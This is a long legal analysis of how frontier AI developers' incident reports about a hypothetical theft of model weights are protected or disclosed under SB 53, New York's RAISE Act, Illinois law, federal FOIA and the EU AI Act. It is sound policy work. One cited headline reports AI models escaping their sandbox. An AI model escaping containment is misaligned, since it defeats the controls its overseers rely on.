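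If the company attaches counsel's memo, it probably can't show the memo to the state and still withhold it from the patients. Most federal appeals courts have rejected this kind of "selective waiver", including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). The Eighth Circuit accepted it in 1978, but few courts have followed it. In California's own courts, a disclosure waives privilege only if the holder made it "without coercion", and a company could argue that a mandatory report is coerced. That argument would be weak for a memo, since the law requires only the four items.

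Congress avoided this uncertainty in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which provides that a company doesn't waive privilege or trade-secret protection by filing a required report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such provision. In New York, a developer could try to rely on federal banking law, because the Department of Financial Services is the state's bank supervisor. Under that law, a person who submits information to a state bank supervisor in the course of any regulatory process doesn't waive privilege. But Congress wrote the rule with banks in mind, and a company would be unwise to attach a privileged memo in the hope that a court would extend the rule to AI.

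*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with people who work on cyber incidents, found that this kind of caution often leads lawyers to tell forensic firms to put few recommendations in writing, or not to write a final report at all. If nobody writes down how the thieves got in, the company has no record of it to give the FBI. Target's arrangement avoids the worst of this, but only if the ordinary inquiry is serious.

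### Inside the receiving office

California receives the report through what Cal OES calls a "secure TFAIA Portal", named after the initials of SB 53's formal title. The Cal OES page gives no information on who reads the reports or how long the office keeps them. Under state law, Cal-CSIC, the cybersecurity center that hosts the portal, includes representatives of the highway patrol, the state's universities, an association of utilities, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, among others. Many organizations could therefore see an incident report unless someone restricts access, though membership in the center doesn't mean that any of them will.

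New York's arrangements are newer. The DFS office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. The office opened its portal to developers on November 10, and the portal requires a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Having a small staff reduces the risk of leaks but also the office's capacity to understand the reports.

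Both statutes restrict access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". California's office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to people with "a specific need to know the information". New York's wording is softer, requiring "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to "personnel authorized to know". In both statutes, the rule directly follows the provision on the quarterly summaries in which large developers assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

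It is unclear whether the rule covers incident reports. If a company answers "yes" to the fourth item on the form, its report is, in ordinary English, related to internal use. The drafters also wrote "any reports" when they could have repeated "summaries". But the rule is in the subdivision on summaries, and the same section elsewhere calls those summaries a "report of assessments". The narrower reading, which covers only summaries, seems more likely. Even the broader reading would not help in the example theft, because the company answered "no".

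Oddly, a need-to-know rule covers a routine quarterly summary, while an account of how a suspected foreign intelligence service stole a model is protected only by the exemption from public-records requests and whatever precautions the office chooses to take. The legislatures probably didn't intend this. No law prevents Cal OES and the DFS office from applying the need-to-know rule to both kinds of document now. Until they do, a company in New York can get some of this protection by making an advance request under the Freedom of Information Law, which obliges the agency to store the material separately.

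Neither statute sets a date for destroying the reports, so general state records law applies, and each agency follows a schedule for how long it keeps each type of record. An incident report could therefore remain on a state server for years after the company has replaced every system it describes. Keeping the report that long would be fairly harmless if the company no longer had an interest in the secret, but riskier if the report listed weaknesses that the company never fixed.

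### The office as a target

A state attacker that has stolen from a developer has a good reason to also break into the office that receives the reports. A single break-in would yield reports from several companies, so the attacker would learn what its victim knew and which other developers had suffered thefts.

Intruders have broken into government reporting systems before. In January 2024, they exploited a flaw in a remote-access device made by Ivanti to enter the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online portal run by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Chemical plants had been legally required to file vulnerability assessments and site security plans there. The agency found no evidence that the intruders had taken any data, but warned companies that they might have seen it. The case closely parallels AI incident reporting because a government office that specialized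 in cybersecurity was holding companies' descriptions of their own weak points. In 2016, hackers entered the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took unpublished earnings announcements. The commission later accused them and a group of traders of making more than $4 million from the information.

Employees can leak confidential files. *Fed employee repeatedly removed sensitive files, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes an inspector general's findings that a Federal Reserve employee repeatedly moved sensitive files to unencrypted devices before retiring in July 2024. Political leaders can also widen access to files. An executive order of January 2025 directed federal agencies to open all their unclassified records to a White House technology unit, according to *DOGE* (2026), a letter from GAO, Congress's audit office. That order didn't apply to state offices, but a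 similar one could cover any copy of a report that a state had sent to a federal agency.

These cases are all federal, so they don't establish how well Cal OES or the DFS office protects its files. But they are reason enough for a company to write its report assuming that the thieves may one day read it. The adequate draft meets that standard. The company can deliver the server address and logs separately, in person or over a channel that the FBI provides, and put only a reference number on the state form. The drawback is that the state's copy is then of little use by itself, so someone in the receiving office has to notice the offer of further evidence and call to follow up.

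## Answering a public-records request for a report in the United States

Suppose in June 2027, a month after the San Francisco company files its reports in version B, a journalist asks every office that might hold a copy for all reports of stolen model weights. Because of the exemptions in all three states, she will probably not get the report from any of them. But she may get more than the company expects, because the exemptions protect the report itself, not everything officials write about it. In version A the company owed no report, so there may be nothing to find.

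### Cal OES's copy

California's constitution gives the people a right of access to information about public business (quoted in the City of Seal Beach's *Compliance with the Public Records Act*), and the Public Records Act puts that right into practice. An agency normally has 10 days to tell a requester whether it holds records that it must release and give its reasons, according to *AB 370* (2025), a briefing for public agencies by the law firm LCW.

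SB 53 exempts the incident reports that developers submit to Cal OES from the Public Records Act, and the exemption never expires. Cal OES can therefore refuse the journalist's request, but SB 53 does not forbid it to release a report. An older text of the Public Records Act, reproduced in a 2017–18 California bill, introduces its main list of exemptions with the words "does not require the disclosure". In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a state appeals court held that an agency may release an exempt record unless some other law forbids it. LAist reported that the contents of the reports "cannot be provided to the public via records requests", which is stricter than the law but probably describes what will happen in practice.

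*Marken* also allows the company to sue to stop a release, but the company would have to show that disclosure was illegal, not merely optional. Trade secret law might be enough to protect a network diagram, but it would not help much with the adequate draft, which contains no trade secrets.

### Why the constitution requires findings

In 2004, California voters amended the state constitution to make it harder for the Legislature to limit public access to government records. Any later statute that does so must include findings that identify the interest it protects and the need to protect it. Courts must also read such limits narrowly.

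The one-sentence finding in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) justifies secrecy on the grounds that publication could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a server address, but it gives little support for withholding the number of reports. The finding does not mention trade secrets. SB 53 also calls for a liberal reading of the whole act, but a statute cannot override the constitution, and one of the act's stated purposes is "to create more transparency".

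### Counts, emails and analysis

If Cal OES keeps a log of submissions, the log is a separate record from the reports. If the exemption is read narrowly to cover only the reports themselves, the office would have to release at least the total number of submissions. An agency generally doesn't have to create a new record to answer a question, so the journalist should ask for the log rather than a count.

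Cal OES could fall back on the Public Records Act's general balancing test, which lets an agency withhold a record when the public interest in withholding it clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The agency could argue that, with so few large developers, thieves might infer from a log showing one report and its date that their victim had noticed them. That argument is reasonable in the weeks after a theft but weak a year later, especially since Cal OES has to publish anonymized totals every year.

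Officials' emails about a report are public records too, even on a private phone, as the California Supreme Court held in *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017). Cal OES could black out any passage that repeats the report, since releasing it would reveal what the exemption protects. The remaining text might show when someone first opened the report and whether anyone called the FBI. A separate exemption for preliminary drafts and memoranda might cover some of these emails, but only if the agency doesn't ordinarily keep them and the public interest clearly favors withholding them.

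Cal OES's own analysis of the theft has stronger protection, from an exemption outside SB 53. That exemption covers investigations and intelligence information, and although it was written mainly for police agencies, it lists Cal OES by name. It might also cover a voluntary report in version A, which SB 53's exemption probably doesn't. The Public Records Act's exemption for information-security records wouldn't help, because it protects only public agencies' computer systems.

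### How Cal OES could lose the exemption

Under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 7921.505*, an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally can't refuse it to others. This waiver rule almost certainly covers records exempt under SB 53, because it applies to "other similar provisions of law" as well as the exemptions it lists. SB 53 is not on that list, and most of the exemptions that are come from the Public Records Act's old section 6254, as the California Legislature's *AB473* shows.

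Some disclosures do not waive the exemption:

- Cal OES gives the report to a government agency that agrees to treat it as confidential. Only people whom the head of that agency has authorized in writing may obtain it, and the agency may use it only for purposes consistent with existing law.
- Cal OES produces the report in discovery or another legal proceeding, or because some other law requires it.
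- An employee leaks the report without authority. The rule applies only to employees acting within the scope of their jobs.
- A clerk releases it by mistake. The California Supreme Court held in *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016) that an accidental release of privileged documents was not a waiver.

The written authorization would have to come from the FBI's director, which could be a nuisance if Cal OES wanted to send the FBI the report quickly. But the Public Records Act does not count federal, state or local employees as members of the public while they are doing their jobs, so giving the report to an FBI agent should not trigger the waiver rule. A confidentiality agreement is still sensible, but Cal OES does not need to delay an urgent transfer to get one.

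Sharing with companies is riskier. If Cal OES forwarded the report to other developers to help them look for the same intruders, the journalist could ask for the same document. Cal OES might reply that the law required the disclosure, because the California Legislature has directed Cal-CSIC to warn "nongovernmental partners" of cyberattacks. A separate alert that describes the attack method and leaves out the victim would be safer.

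### The Legislature's copy

SB 53 allows Cal OES to send incident reports to the Legislature, which is subject to the Legislative Open Records Act instead of the Public Records Act. SB 53 doesn't mention the Legislative Open Records Act, so a copy in a committee's files has no exemption written specifically for it.

The committee could probably still refuse the journalist. The Legislative Open Records Act exempts records that other state laws exempt, as well as most correspondence with individual members. The journalist could argue that SB 53 exempts reports from only one named law. A court would probably reject that argument, because releasing the report would be just as dangerous whichever office held it.

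The bigger risk may be that a legislator discloses a report, since SB 53 doesn't require recipients to keep it secret. Cal OES could first ask the committee for a written promise of confidentiality, or show members the report without leaving them a copy. The Governor's office and the Attorney General are subject to the Public Records Act, but SB 53's exemption should still apply to any copies they hold.

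### New York

Under New York's Freedom of Information Law, the DFS office has five business days to release the records, refuse, or acknowledge the request and estimate when it will decide. Here too, the exemption for incident reports allows the office to refuse but does not require it to. The state's highest court described the law's exemptions as permissive in *Capital Newspapers v. Burns* (1986).

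New York's text addresses copies more fully than California's. The New York State Senate text also exempts any report that the DFS office transmits to "another governmental entity". This covers copies held by the state police, the Attorney General or the state legislature, because the Freedom of Information Law governs legislative records too. It does not cover a copy sent to the FBI or to another state, since New York can only create exemptions from its own law. If the office sent the report to an agency in Texas, the journalist could request it under Texas law.

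New York's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold internal memoranda but not the "statistical or factual tabulations or data" in them, so the number of reports is probably available unless another exemption applies. The office might try refusing to confirm or deny that it holds any reports. In *Abdur-Rashid v. New York City Police Department* (2018), the state's highest court allowed the police to give that answer to two men who asked whether they had been under surveillance. A financial regulator probably couldn't do the same.

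New York also has a security exemption that would help developers. It covers information whose disclosure would jeopardize the ability of an agency, or of an entity that has shared information with an agency, to protect its computer systems. A network diagram that the company emailed after filing would be a good candidate, as would much of a detailed voluntary report in version A.

### A wrong section number in New York

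The RAISE Act's public-records exemption also covers large developers' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. It refers to them as a report of assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but section 1422 is the one that requires developers to send them.

This is probably a copying error. California put the duty in its transparency section, which its exemption correctly cites. New York's drafters moved the duty to the reporting section but left the exemption citing the transparency section. The bill passed the state Senate 58 to 1 and became law on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

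A journalist who argued that the summaries are therefore public would probably lose. Section 1421 requires a safety framework to describe how the developer assesses risk from internal use, so the assessments arise under that section, even though the developer submits the summaries under the next one. Developers submit the summaries "confidentially", and if the exemption didn't cover them, it is hard to see what that clause would exempt.

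The rule on copies has a similar error. It allows the office to transmit both "reports" and "summaries", but the sentence exempting transmitted copies mentions only "any report". Neither error affects the incident report in the example theft. Until the legislature corrects them, a cautious developer could submit the advance trade-secret request with each summary.

### Illinois

Illinois put its public-records exemption in both its AI act and its Freedom of Information Act. The enacted text covers incident reports sent to either the emergency agency or the Attorney General, so both can refuse a journalist's request for them.

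Illinois's law cites the right section for internal-use summaries but the wrong one for employees' reports. It exempts reports "made under Section 30", although the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. Section 30 only preserves duties and rights under other laws. A court would probably correct this, but an engineer deciding whether to report a theft might not want to depend on that.

Illinois also exempts the auditor's notes, work papers and "derivative documents" for the independent audits that begin in 2028, but it has no matching exemption for notes about an incident report. The journalist could argue that the legislature knew how to protect such notes and chose not to. The officials would have to rely on the state's general exemption for preliminary drafts and recommendations, which might not cover a final assessment.

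If the emergency agency refuses the journalist's request, she can sue or ask the state's Public Access Counselor to review the refusal. The counselor works for the Attorney General, who also has a copy of the report.

### Copies in federal hands

Once the FBI, the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has a copy of the report, the journalist can request it under the federal Freedom of Information Act. To withhold it, the agency needs a federal exemption, and several might apply. The state exemptions don't apply to a federal agency, and an agreement with Cal OES to keep the report confidential doesn't release the agency from the federal act.

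Classified material is exempt from disclosure. A company's report doesn't become classified just because an intelligence agency receives it, but the agency's own analysis of which foreign intelligence service was responsible for the incident would very likely be classified.

The act also exempts material that another statute protects, which courts take to mean a federal statute. One such statute broadly covers the National Security Agency's activities. Another protects critical-infrastructure information that a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security with a request for protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects technical data about threats, but Congress let it lapse in the fall of 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so a company should check that it is in force. These protections may depend on how the information reached the government.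 A company that wants them should send its technical evidence directly to the federal agency, with any statement the statute requires, rather than rely on a state office to forward it.

Confidential commercial information has its own exemption, which the Supreme Court broadened in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is essential.

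An unpublished account of a theft of model weights should pass this test easily. The journalist might object that any promise of privacy came from California, so a federal agency that receives the report would be wise to make its own promise. A company can't claim that facts it has already published are confidential. Since 2016, agencies have also generally had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from releasing a record in order to withhold it. Courts have not settled how much this requirement adds for commercial information.

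A federal agency has less freedom than Cal OES to change its mind about information covered by this exemption. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose such information without legal authority. The agency would normally have to notify the company before releasing it, and the company could sue.

If the FBI is investigating, it can withhold law-enforcement records whose release could interfere with a case, reveal investigative techniques or expose a confidential source. The source can be a state agency or a private institution, so both Cal OES and the developer could qualify. In a criminal or national-security investigation, the FBI can also withhold everything the confidential source told it. But it has to show that the source expected confidentiality, because the Supreme Court refused to presume this for every FBI source in *Department of Justice v. Landano*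 (1993). A sentence in the cover letter saying that the report is given in confidence would help show this.

The FBI may also refuse to confirm that it has the report if confirming it would reveal protected information. Its copy is probably at least as safe from the journalist as Cal OES's copy, so fear of a public-records request is a poor reason for a state office to keep a report from the FBI. A federal agency with no investigation under way would have to rely more on the commercial exemption to withhold its copy.

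### Requests so far, and the case for publication

As of early December 2026, no journalist or advocacy group appears to have publicly reported requesting SB 53 incident reports. Cal OES might have had no reports to withhold. According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed.

The nearest real case concerns another California technology law, which requires the Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. The department's first report found none. A commentary published by CalMatters (2026) says its writers then filed a public-records request for the underlying data, and it cites the episode as evidence that transparency laws can leave the public uninformed even about what its government is doing. A journalist who doubted an official total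 of weight thefts could make a similar request, but Cal OES could withhold the reports behind the total.

The main objection to the exemptions is that if the report and the response to it are both secret, the public can't tell whether an official verified the company's claims or even read the report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes a system in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies verify their claims. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* makes the related point that telling Cal OES about an incident is not the same as telling the public. Cal OES has also been slow to publish reviews of its own work. Its report on the 2018 Camp Fire came out about seven years after that fire, and a legislator complained to LAist that this was 10 months after the Los Angeles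 fires began.

Defenders of the exemptions reply that publishing the reports would help attackers. A description of how intruders got past an alarm, for example, could help the next thief. Cal OES does publish spill reports, and its *Public Records Act Request* page directs visitors to a database of them, but knowing where a chemical spilled doesn't usually help anyone cause another spill.

The reply is convincing for technical details and reports of recent thefts, but much weaker for the record of what officials did. After a few months, Cal OES could release the date it received each report, the date someone reviewed it, and whether it went to a federal agency, with the company's name removed. A thief would learn very little from that. The exemption doesn't prevent such a release, and a journalist would have a better chance of getting those dates than the reports themselves.

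### The copies and the rules that apply

| Copy held by | Public-records law | Likely answer to the journalist | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | It can ignore the request | It may have to produce the report in a lawsuit |
| Cal OES, the Governor or California's Attorney General | California Public Records Act | Refusal | Logs and emails are only partly protected |
| California Legislature | Legislative Open Records Act | Probably refusal | SB 53 doesn't mention this law |
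| DFS office, or another New York body that receives a copy | New York Freedom of Information Law | Refusal | Later emails and attachments may need another exemption |
| Either Illinois recipient | Illinois Freedom of Information Act | Refusal | Officials' own notes |
| An agency in another state | That state's law | Depends on the state | The original state's exemption doesn't apply |
| FBI or another federal agency | Federal Freedom of Information Act | Probably refusal | The agency needs a federal exemption |
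| Congress | None | It can ignore the request | Members may choose to publish |
| AI Office | EU document-access rules | Depends on those rules | The American exemptions don't apply |

### Subpoenas and court discovery

In version B, the injured patients are likely to sue. Their lawyers don't need a public-records law, because parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant documents through discovery and can subpoena people outside the case. An exemption from public-records requests is not a privilege against discovery or subpoenas. The lawyers would probably quote the clauses in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act that preserve rights under existing law.

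A report is easiest to get from the developer, because the exemptions apply only to government offices and give the company no grounds to withhold its own copy. Congress's 2022 law on cyber incident reporting keeps reports filed under it out of discovery and out of evidence, but no such rule protects a report filed under the three state laws.

Cal OES could resist a subpoena by claiming California's privilege for official information that a public employee receives in confidence. Unless another law forbids disclosure, a judge must weigh the need for confidentiality against the need for the document in the lawsuit. Injured patients would have a fairly strong claim if they had no other way to learn when the company discovered the theft, but they would have little need for the state's copy if the developer had already produced its own. New York courts apply a similar balancing test.

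Getting documents from a federal agency is harder because a state court generally can't force a federal employee to produce them. The patients would have to ask the agency under its own rules and challenge any refusal in federal court. If the documents would reveal intelligence about the foreign service, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which the patients couldn't overcome however strong their need.

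A judge who orders the company to produce the report can limit who reads it, often to the lawyers and their experts. But documents that lawyers later attach to a motion or use at trial are usually open to the public unless the judge seals them, and California judges need specific reasons to do so. Both the thieves and the journalist who got nothing from Cal OES in June 2027 might be able to read the report in a court file a year or two later.

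## How the European AI Office keeps and shares reports

The San Francisco company sells access to its model in the European Union, so it also has duties to the AI Office in Brussels. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it should probably report the theft in version A within five days, even though nobody has been hurt. The AI Office would then know about a theft that the company doesn't have to report to California or New York. But the office has no duty to tell anyone who could pursue the thieves, and it can share the report with American authorities only in narrow circumstances.

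### Whether a theft without injury counts

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

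The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that any one of them is enough. Theft of weights is not among them. A lawyer could argue that the theft seriously harmed the company's property, but that argument is weak because the company still has its weights and no AI system malfunctioned. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* also describes a case in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", which doesn't fit a break-in where nobody has yet used the stolen copy.

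The Code of Practice goes further. It is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets four deadlines for a first report, depending on what the model's involvement led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights
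- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or considers it reasonably likely. If the company's investigators decided on February 15 that someone had probably copied the weights, the report would be due by February 20. The chapter's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorized "access" to weights, so it may cover an intruder who looked at them and took nothing.

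A signatory should treat the theft in version A as a serious incident and report it. Under the chapter's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so the company could argue that the Code sets deadlines only for serious incidents and that a theft with none of the Act's four outcomes is at most a "near miss", the Code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. But then the five-day deadline would apply only to breaches that had already caused one of the other harms, which is probably not what the drafters meant. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also counts weight exfiltration as a serious incident in its own right.

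The AI Office might soon learn of the theft even if the signatory called it a near miss. Signatories give the office a Model Report for each model, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if a near miss materially undermines that explanation, and it is hard to see how the explanation could still hold if a foreign intelligence service were running its own copy of the model.

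In version B, the hospital's investigators gave the company their evidence on May 3. New York's deadline would then be May 6. The AI Office's would be May 8, because the hospital attack was a cyberattack, and California's would be May 18 at the earliest. The Code also makes the company more likely to connect the attack to its model, because signatories must review police reports, news coverage, social media posts and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. The state laws don't directly require this review.

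### Developers that have not signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Providers that don't rely on a code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, is a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. According to its recitals, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption that signatories comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, by contrast, described signatories as having a "presumption of conformity". The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. Such approval could have extended the five-day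 deadline to companies that never signed.

A non-signatory to the Code therefore has only the Act's own definition and the words "without undue delay" to go by. It could reasonably argue that it need not report the incident in version A. In version B, it would have to report only if the harm to patients' health was serious, so a broken wrist that met the reporting threshold in all three American states might not meet the EU's. The Commission could cite the Code as evidence of good practice, but a court would not have to treat good practice as a legal duty.

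The fines are much larger than in the United States. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million, against a maximum of $1 million in California. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, though providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It has five years to act, and for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct stops, so a company that hid a theft might remain at risk for a long time.

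### The reporting template, field by field

The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the Code's incident commitment, which lists nine items. The right-hand column shows how the company might answer in version A.

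| Field | Possible answer in version A |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or best estimates | February 9 to about February 11, 2027 |
| 2. Harm, and who suffered it | We lost exclusive control of the model. We know of no injuries |
| 3. Chain of events | Intruders used a valid login to enter our network and copied the weights |
| 4. Model involved | [model] |
| 5. Description of the available evidence | Network logs and software the intruders left behind, which we hold separately |
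| 6. The company's response | We closed the login and called the FBI. We cannot recall the copy |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Ask national cyber response teams to contact us for technical indicators |
| 8. Root cause, including the model's outputs and any failed safeguards | The model produced no relevant outputs. We are still investigating the access controls |
| 9. Related patterns, such as near misses | Two unexplained login attempts in January |

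The first report needs only the first seven items, and the company can record that it doesn't yet know something. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report covering all nine items is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm "if possible" and dealt with the related risks, so the company doesn't have to send updates forever just because nobody can recall the stolen copy. The template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal would have expected, according to its *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the company can write this at the top.

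This is far more than the four items on the American forms, and it should give the AI Office a reasonable picture of the theft by the second or third update. However, the list was clearly written for incidents in which a model misbehaves. The root-cause item is mainly about the model's inputs and outputs, which are of little help when someone has copied a stored model. No item covers the suspected attacker. The company could put its suspicion under the chain of events, but the seventh field is more useful because the company can use it to tell the AI Office whom to call.

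The Code lets a signatory redact an incident report only where other EU law requires it. For Model Reports, it also allows redactions required by national security laws, including those of other countries. If the FBI gave the company classified information about the thieves, the company couldn't lawfully pass it to the AI Office, and the incident commitment doesn't address this conflict. The safest course is to keep such information out of the report from the start.

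The Commission has a different template for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Reports on those systems go to national authorities under Article 73 of the Act. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 explicitly excludes reports under Article 55, so the company should not use that template or rely on the guidance for the weight theft.

### Reporting to the office that can fine you

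According to act legal, the Commission makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares such reports to data-breach notices under EU privacy law, which don't automatically lead to penalties, but says it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice.

The statement is useful, but it doesn't promise immunity. Article 55 also requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A report that intruders got in with a contractor's login is fairly good evidence that the company didn't meet that requirement, and the AI Office both receives the report and investigates breaches of Article 55. The company's lawyers would therefore have more reason to keep the details vague than in California or New York, especially in the third and eighth fields.

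### Confidentiality under Article 78

The three American states exempt incident reports from public records requests but set few rules for how officials must protect them. The EU does not specifically exempt these reports from its public-access law, but Article 78 of the EU AI Act gives officials a general duty of confidentiality, and Article 55 expressly applies that duty to information that providers submit.

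The duty covers the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
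- classified information

Trade secrets lose this protection when EU trade-secret law itself permits disclosure, for example when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing to protect the public. The list also protects interests beyond those of companies, so public security could justify withholding the thieves' methods even if the company were willing to publish them.

The second paragraph of Article 78 allows the authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for their original purpose. Deletion can make state attackers harder to identify, because investigators sometimes do so years later by comparing old traces with new ones. The AI Office would have to decide whether such comparisons were still part of the purpose for which it obtained the data.

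The third paragraph covers information that authorities exchange in confidence. In certain sensitive cases, such as high-risk systems that the police use, an authority must consult the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it. This protects governments more than companies. If the San Francisco company files only with the AI Office, no national authority will have supplied the report, so there may be nobody to consult.

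The fourth paragraph of Article 78 matters most for a theft by a foreign state. It preserves any rights and duties the Commission and national authorities already have to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, so the AI Office can't claim that the article forbids every warning. But it doesn't create a duty to warn anyone, and an official who wanted to send the report to a cyber response team would need authority from another provision.

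The fifth paragraph allows exchanges with "regulatory authorities of third countries" only where necessary and only if the Commission or a member state has a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, read the Act as deliberately giving sensitive information to a narrow audience in confidence and a summary to the public. This works well as long as the narrow audience includes the people who need the information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that trade-secret claims can make the Act harder to enforce. A company could abuse such claims in an incident report by labelling its whole account of a theft a trade secret when only the alarm settings qualify.

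### Professional secrecy and access to the Commission's file

EU officials also have a personal duty of secrecy. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, especially about companies, even after they leave their jobs. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the EU's General Court held that information is covered by professional secrecy if only a limited number of people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interests at stake objectively deserve protection. An account of how attackers got past an AI developer's security would meet that test.

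The Commission may have to pay damages if it exposes a confidential source. Stanley Adams, a manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave it evidence of the company's illegal pricing practices in the 1970s. The Commission later handed Roche documents that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses, because he had also failed to protect himself.

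The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026, sets procedural rules for evaluations of general-purpose models and for proceedings that could end in a fine. It extends Article 78 and the treaty's secrecy duty to independent experts the Commission appoints. The Commission must first check an expert's security arrangements.

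Under the same regulation, people outside the Commission can sometimes read a report. Suppose the Commission opens proceedings against a second developer that employed the same contractor, and puts the San Francisco company's report in the case file. After the Commission sends the second developer its preliminary findings, that developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions. The Commission must know their names in advance, and they may not show the documents to their client. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm to the company that supplied it would outweigh the second developer's need to see it.

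CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) objected that the draft gave third parties "overly broad and disproportionate" access, including to unredacted documents. The final rules still allow unredacted access. This access is probably necessary, since a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars should be able to test the evidence against it. But a rival's hired experts could then read a description of the developer's defenses, and the main protection is a promise not to pass it on.

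The Commission can ask a company to identify the business secrets in its documents. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. If the company claims a secret and the Commission disagrees, the company has one week to object, and the Commission can then issue a decision ordering disclosure. The rule protecting secrets in this procedure covers documents the Commission obtained for proceedings it had already opened. An incident report arrives before proceedings open, so Article 78 protects it at first, but the company should still mark its secrets when it files.

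The regulation also lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and to the servers that host it during an evaluation. The Commission may require the company to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A company whose weights had just been stolen would be right to ask for another way to distinguish evaluators from intruders.

### Public access to documents

The journalist who asked Cal OES for reports could send the same request to the European Commission. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to access documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15. If it refuses, she can ask it to reconsider and then go to the General Court or the European Ombudsman.

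The Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine public security, defense, international relations or personal privacy. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, court proceedings or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Unlike Cal OES, the Commission has no discretion to release a document once an exception applies.

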